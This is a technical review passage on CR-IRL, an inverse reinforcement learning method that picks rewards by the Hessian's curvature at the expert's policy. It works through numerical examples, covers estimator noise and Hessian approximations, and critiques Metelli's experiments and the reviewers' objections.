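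The criterion fails when some policy parameters have no effect on the return. The Hessian then has a zero eigenvalue for every reward, so its largest eigenvalue is never negative. The taxi policy had such redundant parameters, so Metelli could not use the criterion there.

Metelli's second criterion minimises the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, under the same constraints. Zero eigenvalues do not affect the sum, but if there are any, $\epsilon$ must be zero. If $\mathrm{tr}_i$ is the trace of $H_i$, the objective is $\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathrm{tr}_i$, which is linear in $\omega$. The constraint on the eigenvalues is still needed because a matrix with a very negative trace can have a positive eigenvalue. This is also a semidefinite program, and Metelli considers both programs impractical for almost all real-world problems.

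CR-IRL therefore uses a heuristic that needs no semidefinite program. It discards every feature whose Hessian has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and reverses the sign of every feature whose Hessian has only positive or zero ones. For the features that remain, it sets

$$\omega=-\frac{\mathrm{tr}}{\|\mathrm{tr}\|_2},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the vector of their traces. Among all weight vectors of length one, the one that points directly away from $\mathrm{tr}$ gives the smallest product with it, and the resulting trace is $-\|\mathrm{tr}\|_2$. None of the remaining traces is positive, so none of the weights is negative. A sum of matrices without positive eigenvalues, with non-negative weights, has no positive eigenvalue either, so the result passes the second-order test.

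Metelli justifies this last step with Weyl's inequality but prints it reversed. The correct version is $\lambda_{\max}(A+B)\le\lambda_{\max}(A)+\lambda_{\max}(B)$, and his conclusion follows from it.

He also describes the first two criteria in terms of social welfare. Minimising the largest eigenvalue is egalitarian because it improves the worst-off direction, while minimising the trace is utilitarian because it improves the total. He states that both give Pareto-optimal solutions, meaning that no other permitted weights lower one eigenvalue without raising another. This is true of the trace, but for the largest eigenvalue it requires the solution to be unique. When a useless parameter fixes that eigenvalue at zero, all the permitted weights tie. The heuristic does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal solution.

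### An example with three features

Suppose the policy has two parameters and three orthonormal reward features have the Hessians

$$H_1=\begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_3=\begin{pmatrix}-5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessians for the three features have traces $-5$, $-4$ and $-4$. With the third feature alone as the reward, the expert would be at a saddle point, so the heuristic drops that feature and gives the other two the weights $(5,4)/\sqrt{41}$. The table compares the result with the solutions of the two semidefinite programs.

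| Criterion | Weights | Eigenvalues | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace heuristic | $(0.78,\ 0.62,\ 0)$ | $-3.75,\ -2.65$ | $-6.40$ |
| Trace, all three features | $(0.66,\ 0.53,\ 0.53)$ | $-5.83,\ -1.72$ | $-7.55$ |
| Largest eigenvalue, first two features | $(0.55,\ 0.83,\ 0)$ | $-3.05,\ -3.05$ | $-6.10$ |
| Largest eigenvalue, all three features | $(0.51,\ 0.86,\ 0.03)$ | $-3.06,\ -3.06$ | $-6.11$ |

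Keeping the third feature lowers the trace from $-6.40$ to $-7.55$, and the Hessian stays negative definite because the first two features outweigh the third's positive eigenvalue. Metelli acknowledges that the heuristic can lose the best solution by discarding such a feature. The eigenvalue criterion gives the third feature almost no weight, because that feature would further flatten the direction that is already flattest.

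The heuristic's result also depends on the basis chosen for the space of rewards. If we replace the first and third features with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, the features are still orthonormal and span the same rewards. The heuristic now keeps the sum, whose Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(-9,\,0)/\sqrt2$, and discards the difference, whose Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,-2)/\sqrt2$. It reaches a trace of $-7.52$ instead of $-6.40$. CR-IRL obtains its features from a singular value decomposition that does not use curvature, so the rewards it discards depend partly on an arbitrary choice of basis. The two semidefinite programs would return the same reward in either basis.

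### The case for a sharp peak

Metelli likens the search for what he calls the "sharpest hyper-paraboloid" to margin methods, which look for a reward that makes the expert's policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell's linear program was an early example. The likeness is closest for the eigenvalue criterion, because a change of length $r$ in the policy parameters reduces the expected return by at least $\tfrac12r^2|\lambda_{\max}|$, to second order. With $r=0.1$, this minimum loss is 0.015 under the eigenvalue criterion's weights for the first two features and 0.009 under the trace criterion's weights for all three. The trace measures the average loss over random directions, which is smaller for the first reward (0.015) than for the second (0.019).

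Unlike Ng and Russell's margin, curvature compares the expert's policy only with policies very close to it. A reward can have a sharp peak at the expert's policy and a higher peak elsewhere, as the quartic reward did, with its better mean at $-2$.

A second argument is that a sharp reward helps an agent learn faster. At a small displacement $\Delta$ from the expert's parameters, the gradient is about $H\Delta$, so a gradient ascent step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1+\alpha\lambda$. More negative eigenvalues shrink the error faster, as long as the steps do not overshoot. But multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10, so part of the gain comes only from the reward's scale.

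With the best learning rate, learning speed depends on the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest. In the example, both eigenvalues are $-3.05$ under the eigenvalue criterion's weights for the first two features, so a single step removes the whole error in the quadratic approximation. Each step leaves 17% of the error under the heuristic's weights, so a hundredfold reduction takes 3 steps. Under the trace criterion's weights, each step leaves 54% and the same reduction takes 8 steps. The reward with the most negative trace is therefore the slowest of the three to learn. Metelli notes that learning speed also depends on the algorithm, and a method that corrects for curvature would remove much of this difference.

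Neither argument shows that the expert wants the sharper reward. Consider the expert at 0.5 in the two-target example, with the third feature $(a-0.5)^2$, and suppose she does not care about this feature. Her weights, rescaled to length one, are $(0.95,\,0.32,\,0)$, and the second derivative of her return is $-2.53$. Among all weights of length one that make the gradient zero, $(0.74,\,0.25,\,-0.62)$ gives the sharpest peak, with a second derivative of $-3.22$. The criterion thus gives the third feature a large negative weight, because penalising distance from 0.5 makes the peak sharper. More demonstrations would not correct this, since the expert would choose 0.5 whether or not she cared about the third feature.

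Both rewards also lead a new agent to a mean of 0.5, so the choice between them does no harm while the task stays the same. The choice matters if someone reads the weights as a description of her preferences or uses them in a task where the features trade off differently.

Curvature can be evidence about the reward if we have a model of the expert's mistakes. An expert who makes errors will stray further in directions where errors reduce her return only slightly, so the spread of her behaviour shows how sharply her return falls in each direction. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples (2012)* builds on a related idea by including the determinant of the negative Hessian in a likelihood. CR-IRL has no model of error and uses sharpness only as a preference when choosing among rewards.

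For an expert who receives an entropy bonus, sharpness cannot rank the rewards at all. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the search for a reward as two nested optimisations. The inner one finds the best policy for a reward, bonus included, and the outer one adjusts the reward to fit the demonstrations. They prove that at the inner optimum, if the policy class contains the exact solution, the Hessian of $J_\alpha$ is

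$$\nabla^2_\theta J_\alpha=-\alpha F,\qquad F=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\theta(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. It contains no reward term, so all rewards that explain the same policy in this way have the same curvature. For the expert who chooses between two actions 90 to 10, $F$ is 0.09 and the second derivative is $-0.09\alpha$. Equal curvature is expected, because rewards that fit such an expert in a single environment differ only by shaping. The expert's policy and the environment's dynamics therefore fix the curvature of the full objective up to the factor $\alpha$, so there is nothing to maximise by choosing among these rewards.

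### Rescaling the policy parameters

The ranking also depends on the units of the policy parameters. Suppose the analyst replaces $\theta_2$ by $2\eta_2$, so that a unit change in the new parameter equals two units of the old one. The policies are the same, but every second derivative with respect to the second parameter becomes four times as large. The first two Hessians turn into

$$\begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&-4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-12\end{pmatrix}.$$

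Their traces change from $-5$ and $-4$ to $-8$ and $-13$, so the second feature now looks sharper than the first. The heuristic's weights move from $(0.78,\,0.62)$ to $(0.52,\,0.85)$, even though the expert and the task are the same.

A maximum stays a maximum and a saddle stays a saddle under this change of parameters. If $D$ is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, the new Hessian at a stationary point is $D^{\top}HD$. This holds even for a nonlinear change, because the extra term it produces is a multiple of the gradient, which is zero there. For any invertible $D$, the new Hessian has the same number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as $H$.

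Ordinary gradient ascent has the same weakness. Furmston and Lever (2015) point out in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* that rescaling the parameters changes its direction, and that it progresses slowly if some parameters affect the return much more than others. The natural gradient corrects for this by using the Fisher matrix, and the same correction works for curvature.

Under a change of parameters, $F$ becomes $D^{\top}FD$, so $F^{-1}H$ becomes $D^{-1}F^{-1}HD$, which has the same eigenvalues and trace. If $F$ is the identity matrix in the original parameters, it is $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,4)$ in the new ones. Multiplying the new Hessians by its inverse gives back $\mathrm{diag}(-4,\,-1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(-1,\,-3)$, with traces of $-5$ and $-4$.

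The corrected matrix $F^{-1}H$ is also easier to interpret, because it compares the loss of return with the change in behaviour, however the policy is parameterised. This is because, to second order, $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ measures how far a step $\Delta$ moves the policy's action probabilities. $F$ has no inverse if some parameters have no effect on the policy, but these can be removed first, which would also remove the zero eigenvalues that blocked the eigenvalue criterion. CR-IRL does not make this correction.

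### Rescaling the rewards

Metelli requires orthonormal features because multiplying a reward by a constant multiplies its trace by the same constant. Without orthonormal features, the result would depend on the features' units, as it did for GIRL. Doubling the second feature in the example changes its trace to $-8$ and the heuristic's weights to $(0.53,\,0.85)$. The feature itself is also twice as large, so its contribution relative to the first rises from 0.8 to 3.2. In general, multiplying a feature by $c$ multiplies its relative contribution by $c^2$.

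Making the features orthonormal removes the effect of their units on the ranking, but one still has to choose a norm. CR-IRL fixes the reward's Euclidean norm over the recorded state-action pairs, so a pair the expert visited once counts as much as one she visited a thousand times. Weighting the pairs by how often she visited them would be just as reasonable and could change the ranking.

With non-negative weights that sum to one, as in GIRL, the trace and eigenvalue criteria differ more. The trace is linear in the weights, so its minimum lies at a corner of the simplex. In the example, minimizing the trace puts all the weight on the first feature, and the flattest direction then has a curvature of only $-1$. The eigenvalue criterion is more stable here and gives $(0.4,\,0.6)$ on the first two features, the same ratio as before.

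Shaping shows how arbitrary the norm can be. In the driver example, one version of the reward gave 0, 80 and 30 at the three destinations, and the constructed version gave $-36$, 36 and $-9$ at the moment of choice. They differ only by shaping, so they have the same Hessian, but their lengths as vectors are 85.4 and 51.7. After normalisation, the second version appears 65% sharper than the first, although the driver's return depends on $\theta$ in the same way under both. The model-free version of CR-IRL builds all its rewards from advantages, so it at least compares rewards of the same kind. The version that uses the Bellman equation and a transition model compares the lengths of different reward vectors, so its ranking could differ.

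### Noise and cost

Furmston and Lever note that estimates of the Hessian are noisier than estimates of the gradient. In the two-target example with $\sigma=1$, a single demonstrated action gives a gradient estimate with a standard deviation of 2.4 and a Hessian estimate with a standard deviation of 4.9, each with its best baseline. If the expert is more consistent and $\sigma=0.1$, the gradient's standard deviation falls to 0.24, but the Hessian's stays at 4.9 and would be 113 without a baseline. At this $\sigma$, estimating the second derivative of $-2$ to within a standard error of 0.2 takes about 600 actions with the baseline and 320,000 without it.

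Long trajectories make the difference worse, because $W$ contains the square of a sum of scores. If a trajectory has 100 steps whose scores are independent normal variables with variance 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 10, while $W$ has a standard deviation of 141. Multiplying the reward at time $t$ by a version of $W$ that includes only the actions up to $t$ can reduce the noise, as in G(PO)MDP. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization (2025)* derives an estimator with a size bound that does not grow with trajectory length, unlike the bound for the older form.

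The number of policy parameters matters even more for the second-order test. Suppose the true Hessian is $-I$ with 100 parameters, so every direction has a curvature of $-1$, and each entry of the estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors largely cancel in the trace, so its estimate is close to $-100$. But the eigenvalues of the error matrix range from about $-2$ to 2, so the largest eigenvalue of the estimated Hessian is about $+1$. The heuristic would discard the feature as a saddle, although the expert is at a clear maximum.

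Some methods estimate a Hessian without scores, by perturbing the parameters at random and observing how the return changes. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation (2026)* bounds the total squared error of such an estimator with an optimal baseline. The bound contains the factor $d(d+2)$ for $d$ parameters, so going from 10 parameters to 100 raises the bound at least 85-fold. These methods also need returns from the perturbed policies, but demonstrations come only from the expert's policy.

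Averaging can also reduce noise. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control (2025)* describes optimisers that keep a running average of the Hessian across updates, which helps an algorithm that takes many steps with a few samples each. CR-IRL, however, evaluates the Hessian at a single policy and has already averaged over all the demonstrations.

The computation also grows quickly with the number of policy parameters, $k$, and recorded state-action pairs, $|D|$. Metelli gives $O(k^2|D|^2)$ for computing the feature Hessians, since there can be as many features as recorded pairs. In the taxi problem, with 240 parameters, each Hessian has 28,920 distinct entries.

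The trace alone takes much less computation, because it needs only the diagonal. For a related matrix, *An Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes (2012)* shows that the computation per sample is proportional to the number of parameters for the diagonal and to the square of that number for the full matrix. With 240 parameters, the diagonal therefore takes 240 times less computation. However, the diagonal is not enough for the second-order test, since a saddle such as $xy$ has zeros on the diagonal of its Hessian.

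The test takes less computation if we multiply the estimated Hessian by vectors without forming the matrix. The product of $\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^{\top}$ and a vector $v$ is $\nabla\log p$ times the number $\nabla\log p^{\top}v$, which takes on the order of $k$ operations. Automatic differentiation handles the other term of $W$ in a similar number of operations. Repeated products find the largest eigenvalue, and its sign determines the test's result, subject to the same sampling noise.

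### Approximating the Hessian

Research on policy optimisation has produced cheaper and less noisy approximations. They start from another form of the Hessian, which replaces whole-trajectory returns with Q-values. Write $u=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the score and $\mathbb{E}_\rho$ for the sum over state-action pairs weighted by their discounted occupancy. Furmston and Lever give the decomposition

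$$\nabla^2_\theta J=H_{uu}+H_{\log}+H_{uQ}+H_{uQ}^{\top},$$

$$H_{uu}=\mathbb{E}_\rho[Q\,uu^{\top}],\qquad H_{\log}=\mathbb{E}_\rho[Q\,\nabla^2_\theta\log\pi_\theta],\qquad H_{uQ}=\mathbb{E}_\rho[u\,(\nabla_\theta Q)^{\top}].$$

Replacing $Q$ with the advantage in both $H_{uu}$ and $H_{\log}$ leaves their sum unchanged. For a softmax policy with logits linear in its parameters, or a Gaussian policy with fixed variance and a mean linear in its parameters, $\nabla^2\log\pi$ is the same for all actions in a state. The $H_{\log}$ term is then zero because the advantages in each state average to zero under the policy.

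$H_{uQ}$ is the difficult part because it requires the derivative of the Q-function with respect to the policy. Furmston and Lever show that $H_{uQ}$ vanishes at a local optimum if the policy class is rich enough that changing a parameter never improves the value of one state while worsening that of another. In their example of a class that fails this condition, the agent is in a maze where several squares look alike to it but require different moves.

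Dropping $H_{uQ}$ from a policy class that fails the condition can hide a saddle. Return to the expert with two actions, rewarded by $-w(a_1^2+a_2^2)+(1-w)a_1a_2$, and suppose that she takes the actions one after the other, without discounting. Raising the mean of the second action helps after a positive first action and hurts after a negative one, so the condition fails. The first two terms of the decomposition add up to

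$$\begin{pmatrix}-2w&0\\0&-2w\end{pmatrix},$$

and the off-diagonal entries $1-w$ come entirely from $H_{uQ}$. At $w=0.2$ the full Hessian has eigenvalues of 0.4 and $-1.2$, but without $H_{uQ}$ both are $-0.4$. The approximation would accept a saddle as a maximum.

Manivannan and Venkataraman (2026), in *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition*, give a different reason for dropping the term. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a separate model that estimates the Q-function. They argue that if the critic learns much faster than the actor, one can treat it as fixed during each policy update, so its derivative with respect to the policy parameters is close to zero. But holding the critic fixed during an update doesn't show that the true Q-function is insensitive to the policy, and a critic that tracks the policy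 closely has to change whenever the policy does.

Of the two approximations tested, ACGN1 keeps the first two terms, with advantages in place of Q-values, and ACGN2 keeps only $H_{\log}$. Over five random seeds, both learned faster than REINFORCE and the natural gradient on two tasks with discrete actions, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The gains were smaller and noisier on two simulated robots, whose neural-network policies lack the concavity that ACGN2 relies on.

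That concavity makes ACGN2 unsuitable for the inverse problem. Furmston and Lever prove that $H_{\log}$ has no positive eigenvalue when rewards are non-negative and the logarithm of the policy is concave in the parameters. This helps an optimiser, because a small enough step along the exact update direction is guaranteed to raise the return. But $H_{\log}$ has no positive eigenvalue under any non-negative reward, even one that makes the expert's policy the worst, so the signs of its eigenvalues cannot identify the rewards that the expert maximises.

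In the example of the driver with three speeds, adding 4 to the reward $(-4,4,-1)$ and to its opposite $(4,-4,1)$ makes both non-negative without changing their true second derivatives, which are $-1.14$ and $1.14$. The average reward becomes 4 in both cases, so $H_{\log}$ is $-2.12$ for both and does not distinguish the reward that the driver's policy maximises from the one it minimises. ACGN1 does recover the true values here, because there is only one decision and $H_{uQ}$ is zero.

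Sevriukov and colleagues avoid estimating the Hessian by replacing it with $\alpha F$, with the sign reversed because their inner problem is a minimisation. They summarise the stream of scores in a sketch of $m$ rows instead of storing $F$ in full. This reduces the memory for $d$ parameters from the order of $d^2$ to $md$. With 10,000 parameters and 64 rows, that is 640,000 numbers instead of 100 million. On a linear-quadratic regulator, the best sketch reduced peak memory use by a factor of 1.31. The replacement suits their aim of working out how the optimal policy responds to a change in the reward, but it cannot rank rewards because it is the same matrix for all of them.

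## What the experiments with the Hessian criterion show

Metelli tested CR-IRL on a taxi gridworld, on linear-quadratic regulators and on a car that has to climb a hill. He writes that the literature has no formal definition of a good reward, so he judges each reward by training a new agent with it and measuring how quickly the agent learns, how much true reward it collects and how far its final policy is from the expert's. A reward can score well on all these measures without being the expert's reward.

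### The taxi

The taxi drives on a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked squares and takes him to another. It earns 20 points for a delivery, and loses 1 for every step and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. Metelli fitted a softmax policy to the optimal policy and recorded 100 trajectories, either following the fitted policy throughout or taking a random action on 10% of the steps. He then used REINFORCE to train a new softmax policy on each reward, starting from random behaviour and averaging the results over 40 runs.

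At both noise levels, the agent learned faster from CR-IRL's reward than from the true reward. Behavioural cloning did much worse when the expert sometimes acted at random.

Two other methods used the same compatible features. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the expert's feature totals while assuming as little else as possible about her behaviour, produced a reward that made learning slow. Linear-programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL) returns a policy instead of a reward. Its policy was closer to the expert's than the cloned policy was, but it earned less reward because it did not learn to pick up and drop off passengers well. Both methods need transition probabilities, which Metelli estimated from the demonstrations, but an expert who makes no mistakes never shows where the wrong actions lead.

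Metelli also varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000, which affected CR-IRL only when the expert was noisy. He explains that more demonstrations include more of the expert's mistakes, which the reward does not penalise. Much of the reward's effect may therefore come from the rule that gives every unvisited state-action pair the lowest recorded reward, because the rule no longer penalises a mistake once the expert has made it.

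### The regulators

In the one-dimensional regulator, the next state is $s+a$ plus noise, and the reward is $-0.9s^2-0.9a^2$. The expert's average action is about $-0.615s$, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 or 0.01. Metelli gave CR-IRL 20 trajectories of 100 steps and compared the reward it recovered with the true reward, the advantage function, and the rewards from GIRL with two sets of features. The table gives the estimated derivatives of the return at the expert's parameter when the variance is 0.01.

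| Reward | Gradient | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | $0.03\pm0.09$ | $-6.4\pm5.8$ |
| Advantage function | $0.9\pm1.5$ | $-223\pm114$ |
| GIRL with $s^2$ and $a^2$ | about $10^{-14}$ | $-6.2\pm5.0$ |
| GIRL with $\lvert s\rvert$ and $\lvert a\rvert$ | about $10^{-14}$ | $-17\pm33$ |
| CR-IRL | $-0.8\pm55$ | $-28{,}702\pm2{,}586$ |

The estimated second derivatives make CR-IRL's peak look thousands of times sharper than the true reward's, but they are hard to compare. The true reward and its advantage function differ only by shaping, so their second derivatives should be almost the same. The estimates differ by a factor of 35. With the coefficients Metelli gives, the second derivative of the true return is about $-125$. Evidently, either he rescaled some of the rewards or the estimates are far off.

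Dividing the gradient by the second derivative removes the scale and estimates how far the peak is from the expert's parameter. Calculated from the spread of each gradient estimate, this distance is about 0.002 for CR-IRL and 0.014 for the true reward, so CR-IRL's peak is close to the expert in the data. But GIRL's gradients of $10^{-14}$ suggest that Metelli computed the table on the same demonstrations he used to fit the rewards, which makes a close match easier to achieve.

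He then trained a new agent from a starting parameter of $-0.2$. At variance 0.01, CR-IRL's reward brought the agent closer to the expert's parameter than any alternative did, and did so faster. At variance 1, the agent settled well away from the optimal parameter but lost little return, because the noise in its actions affected the return more than their average did. CR-IRL was less sensitive than GIRL to the number of demonstrations, which ranged from 2 to 20.

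GIRL with the features $s^2$ and $a^2$ recovered the true reward almost exactly in this problem, although its result varied with the demonstrations. CR-IRL's reward looked quite different, yet the policy learned faster with it, so learning speed doesn't reliably show whether a method has recovered the expert's reward.

Metelli used two-dimensional regulators to compare the criteria for choosing weights. In the first, the two coordinates were independent. In the second, they influenced each other, but the fitted policy controlled them separately. The table gives the two eigenvalues of the Hessian for each recovered reward.

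| Criterion | Independent coordinates | Coupled coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | $-13{,}400,\ -13{,}400$ | $-27{,}900,\ -21{,}800$ |
| Trace | $-27{,}200,\ -6{,}660$ | $-294{,}000,\ -1{,}580$ |
| Trace heuristic | $-15{,}800,\ -7{,}790$ | $-172{,}000,\ -7{,}760$ |

Minimising the trace made one direction of the coupled problem 186 times as steep as the other, while the eigenvalue criterion kept them nearly equal. On that problem, the eigenvalue criterion's reward also trained the agent faster than the true reward and brought it closer to the best parameters. When the coordinates were independent, the three criteria performed about equally, and the true reward brought the agent closest to the optimum. The average returns were almost the same in every case, so the choice of criterion had little effect on performance.

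### Car on the Hill

In this version of the mountain-car problem, the car gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top at a safe speed, $-1$ for leaving the track on the other side or going too fast, and 0 otherwise. Metelli computed the expert's policy with fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the Q-function on a fixed batch of transitions. He recorded 20 demonstrations at each of three noise levels, with 0%, 10% or 20% of actions chosen at random. CR-IRL then used a Gaussian policy whose mean was a weighted sum of 1,600 bump-shaped functions spread over position and speed.

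The new agent also learned by fitted Q-iteration, which does not use policy gradients. It learned faster from CR-IRL's reward than from the true reward at all three noise levels. When the expert was noise-free, the agent matched the expert after one iteration. Cloning also matched the noise-free expert. As the noise increased, cloning got worse, but the agent trained on CR-IRL's reward still reached the top in nearly the minimum number of steps.

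### Why the recovered reward trains faster

The published paper (Metelli) calls it unexpected that an agent learns faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. The agent learns faster partly because CR-IRL builds its rewards from advantages, which compare actions as soon as the agent takes them.

Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal, receives 1 on arrival, and discounts by 0.95 per step. Going straight there is worth $0.95^9\approx0.630$. Stepping away first delays arrival by two steps and is worth $0.95^{11}\approx0.569$. The true reward gives 0 for either first step, so the agent has to learn the difference from the reward at the goal. A reward equal to the advantage gives 0 for the right step and $-0.061$ for the wrong one, so the agent can tell them apart immediately.

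The result after one iteration on the hill fits this explanation. Fitted Q-iteration normally starts from a Q-function of zero, so its estimate after one iteration is the immediate reward. An agent that considered only the next reward could therefore match the expert under the recovered reward. Under the true reward, such an agent would have no guidance in the valley, where every action gives 0.

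The comparison is also uneven because CR-IRL's reward contains information from the demonstrations, while an agent trained on the true reward has to find a good route by trial and error. A fairer test would let that agent use the demonstrations too, for instance by starting from the cloned policy.

The size of the reward probably explains little of the difference in the taxi and regulator tests. Metelli trained those agents with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying the reward by 10 would hardly change how fast they learn.

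### How much the Hessian contributes

The most direct evidence that the Hessian helps comes from the one-dimensional regulator with variance 0.01, where an agent learned faster with CR-IRL's reward than with the plain advantage function. Both rewards let the agent compare actions immediately, so this cannot explain the difference. But CR-IRL's reward also included a penalty for straying from the demonstrations, and learning was slow and erratic without it. The comparison therefore does not separate the Hessian's effect from the penalty's.

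In the taxi tests, the Hessian heuristic did better than maximum entropy and LPAL with the compatible features, although poor transition estimates hurt those two methods. Metelli then tried 100 proto-value functions, which are features generated automatically from how states connect, after removing the part of each that affects the gradient. LPAL did best with these features at both noise levels, and the Hessian heuristic was only slightly better than maximum entropy when the expert was noise-free. Metelli suggests that the new features could not represent a sharp maximum, and concludes that the two phases of CR-IRL, choosing features and choosing weights, depend on each other.

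A cleaner experiment would keep the compatible features and the penalty, but choose the weights at random from those that pass the second-order test. If agents learned equally fast with these rewards, the sharp peak would not be the reason for CR-IRL's success.

For a policy with one parameter, we can calculate what the heuristic selects. Each feature's Hessian is then a single number, so the heuristic does not discard any features as saddles. Without the baseline, this number is the sum over the recorded steps of the feature's value times $\gamma^tW(\tau)/N$, where $W(\tau)$ is the trajectory's factor in the Hessian estimate. The reward of fixed length with the sharpest peak points directly away from these coefficients:

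$$R(s_t,a_t)\ \propto\ -\gamma^t\,W(\tau),$$

apart from a correction that keeps the reward compatible. For the two-target expert with a mean of 0.5 and $\sigma=1$, this gives $1-(a-0.5)^2$. The reward is 1 at her average action, 0 one standard deviation away and $-3$ two standard deviations away. It penalises departures from her average action whatever her reason for choosing it.

In the regulator, each trajectory has 100 steps but only one value of $W$. All its steps therefore get rewards of the same sign before the correction, and a good action can get a low reward because of accumulated noise in the rest of the trajectory. With 20 trajectories, the Hessian provides 20 values of $W$ for rewards at about 2,000 recorded steps. Interpolation between neighbouring points can smooth out some of this noise, but the reward could easily fit chance patterns in the demonstrations.

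In the noise-free hill test, the Hessian may have contributed nothing. The car always starts in the same state, and both its dynamics and the expert's policy are deterministic, so all 20 demonstrations should be identical. The variance-minimising baseline then equals the return of that one trajectory, and the estimated Hessian is zero for every feature. The agent still matched the expert, probably because of interpolation and the penalty.

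### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS published three reviews of Metelli's paper. One reviewer recommended acceptance and called the experiments promising. Another, who raised the overfitting concern described earlier, asked what the method adds to behavioural cloning and wanted tests beyond the original task. The calculation above supports the concern about overfitting, since the selected reward can do little more than describe the expert's policy.

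In his thesis, Metelli leaves tests of transfer to future work. In the 2020 journal article, Metelli and colleagues again emphasise that learning is faster with the recovered reward than with the true one, and they do not mention transfer in the abstract.

A sharper peak could not solve the transfer problem, because demonstrations from one environment leave part of the reward undetermined. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates. They first use each available environment in turn, then pick the one that should reveal the most about the still uncertain parts of the reward. They measure information with a Hessian of the optimal value, taken with respect to the reward weights instead of the policy parameters. If an environment gives zero curvature in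 some direction, as it does for shaping, no amount of data from it can determine the reward in that direction. In their experiments, this approach needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

The same reviewer objected that the taxi test favoured CR-IRL. The noisy expert followed a softmax policy mixed with random actions, and CR-IRL used that same model. The clone used a softmax without the mixture, so it had to fit the random actions as if they were deliberate. The reviewer thought this could account for all of CR-IRL's advantage over cloning.

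The published paper partly answers this objection by adding a clone fitted with the correct 10% noise, and Metelli still describes cloning as very sensitive to noise. However, he trained the agent on CR-IRL's reward without random actions. A clone that keeps the expert's noise attempts a random pick-up or drop-off about once every 30 steps, and most of these attempts lose 10 points. A fair comparison would fit the clone with the noise, then remove the noise before running it.

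The reviewer also wanted demonstrations from outside the assumed policy model. The Car on the Hill experiment partly meets this request, because Metelli computed the expert's policy with decision trees, whereas CR-IRL fitted a Gaussian policy. He reports that the fitted policy earned significantly less than the expert, but an agent trained with the recovered reward still reached about the expert's level.

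The third reviewer doubted the method would scale, because it processes the whole dataset at once, and asked whether it could work on small batches or streaming data. With 100,000 recorded state-action pairs, the matrix for the second decomposition could take 80 gigabytes in double precision. Metelli names Atari games as a future test but does not propose a streaming version.

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published. *Reward Compatibility* has a similar name but uses a different measure, which is how far the expert's return falls short of the best return under a candidate reward.

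### Experts who switch between sub-policies

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) extends CR-IRL to experts who divide a task into stages. It uses options, each with a sub-policy, a set of states where it can start and a probability of stopping in each state. When an option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

The expert now has two sets of parameters, $\theta$ for the actions within options and $\vartheta$ for stopping, and the gradient has to vanish for both. For $\theta$, the condition is the same as in CR-IRL, except that Q-values also depend on the current option $o$. For $\vartheta$, it is

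$$\sum_{s,o}\mu(s,o)\,\nabla_\vartheta\beta_o(s)\,A(s,o)=0,$$

where $\mu$ measures how often each option is active on arrival in each state, $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability of stopping, and $A(s,o)$ is the advantage of continuing with the option over choosing again. If each option had a separate stopping parameter in each state and the expert sometimes stopped and sometimes continued, every visited $A(s,o)$ would have to be zero. The expert would then be indifferent about when to switch, just as the full softmax policy made her indifferent between actions.

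The algorithm finds the Q-functions that satisfy both conditions and turns them into a separate reward for each option:

$$R_o(s,a)=Q(s,o,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_o(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,o,a')+\beta_o(s)\,A(s,o).$$

The first two terms are the advantage of an action within the option. The last term adjusts the reward for the chance that the option stops.

To choose the weights, Hwang and colleagues estimate one Hessian for $\theta$ and another for $\vartheta$. They discard features with indefinite Hessians and collect the remaining traces in the vectors $t_\theta$ and $t_\vartheta$. The weights are

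$$w=-\frac1{\sqrt2}\Big(\frac{t_\theta}{\|t_\theta\|}+\frac{t_\vartheta}{\|t_\vartheta\|}\Big).$$

Dividing by the lengths stops one set of parameters from dominating. If the traces of two features are $(-3,-4)$ for $\theta$ and $(-40,-30)$ for $\vartheta$, both features get a weight of 0.99, even though the second vector is ten times longer.

Checking the Hessians separately, like checking one parameter at a time, can miss a saddle that involves both sets of parameters. A complete test would also need the mixed derivatives, which describe how changes in actions and stopping interact.

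The first experiment used a grid of four connected rooms, with the agent starting in the upper left room and the goal in the lower right. The agent loses 1 point per step, and its moves fail a third of the time. From 50 demonstrations, the method recovered a reward that trained an agent faster than the original reward or the one from maximum entropy. To compare the methods, Hwang and colleagues averaged the options' rewards, weighted by the higher-level policy's probabilities.

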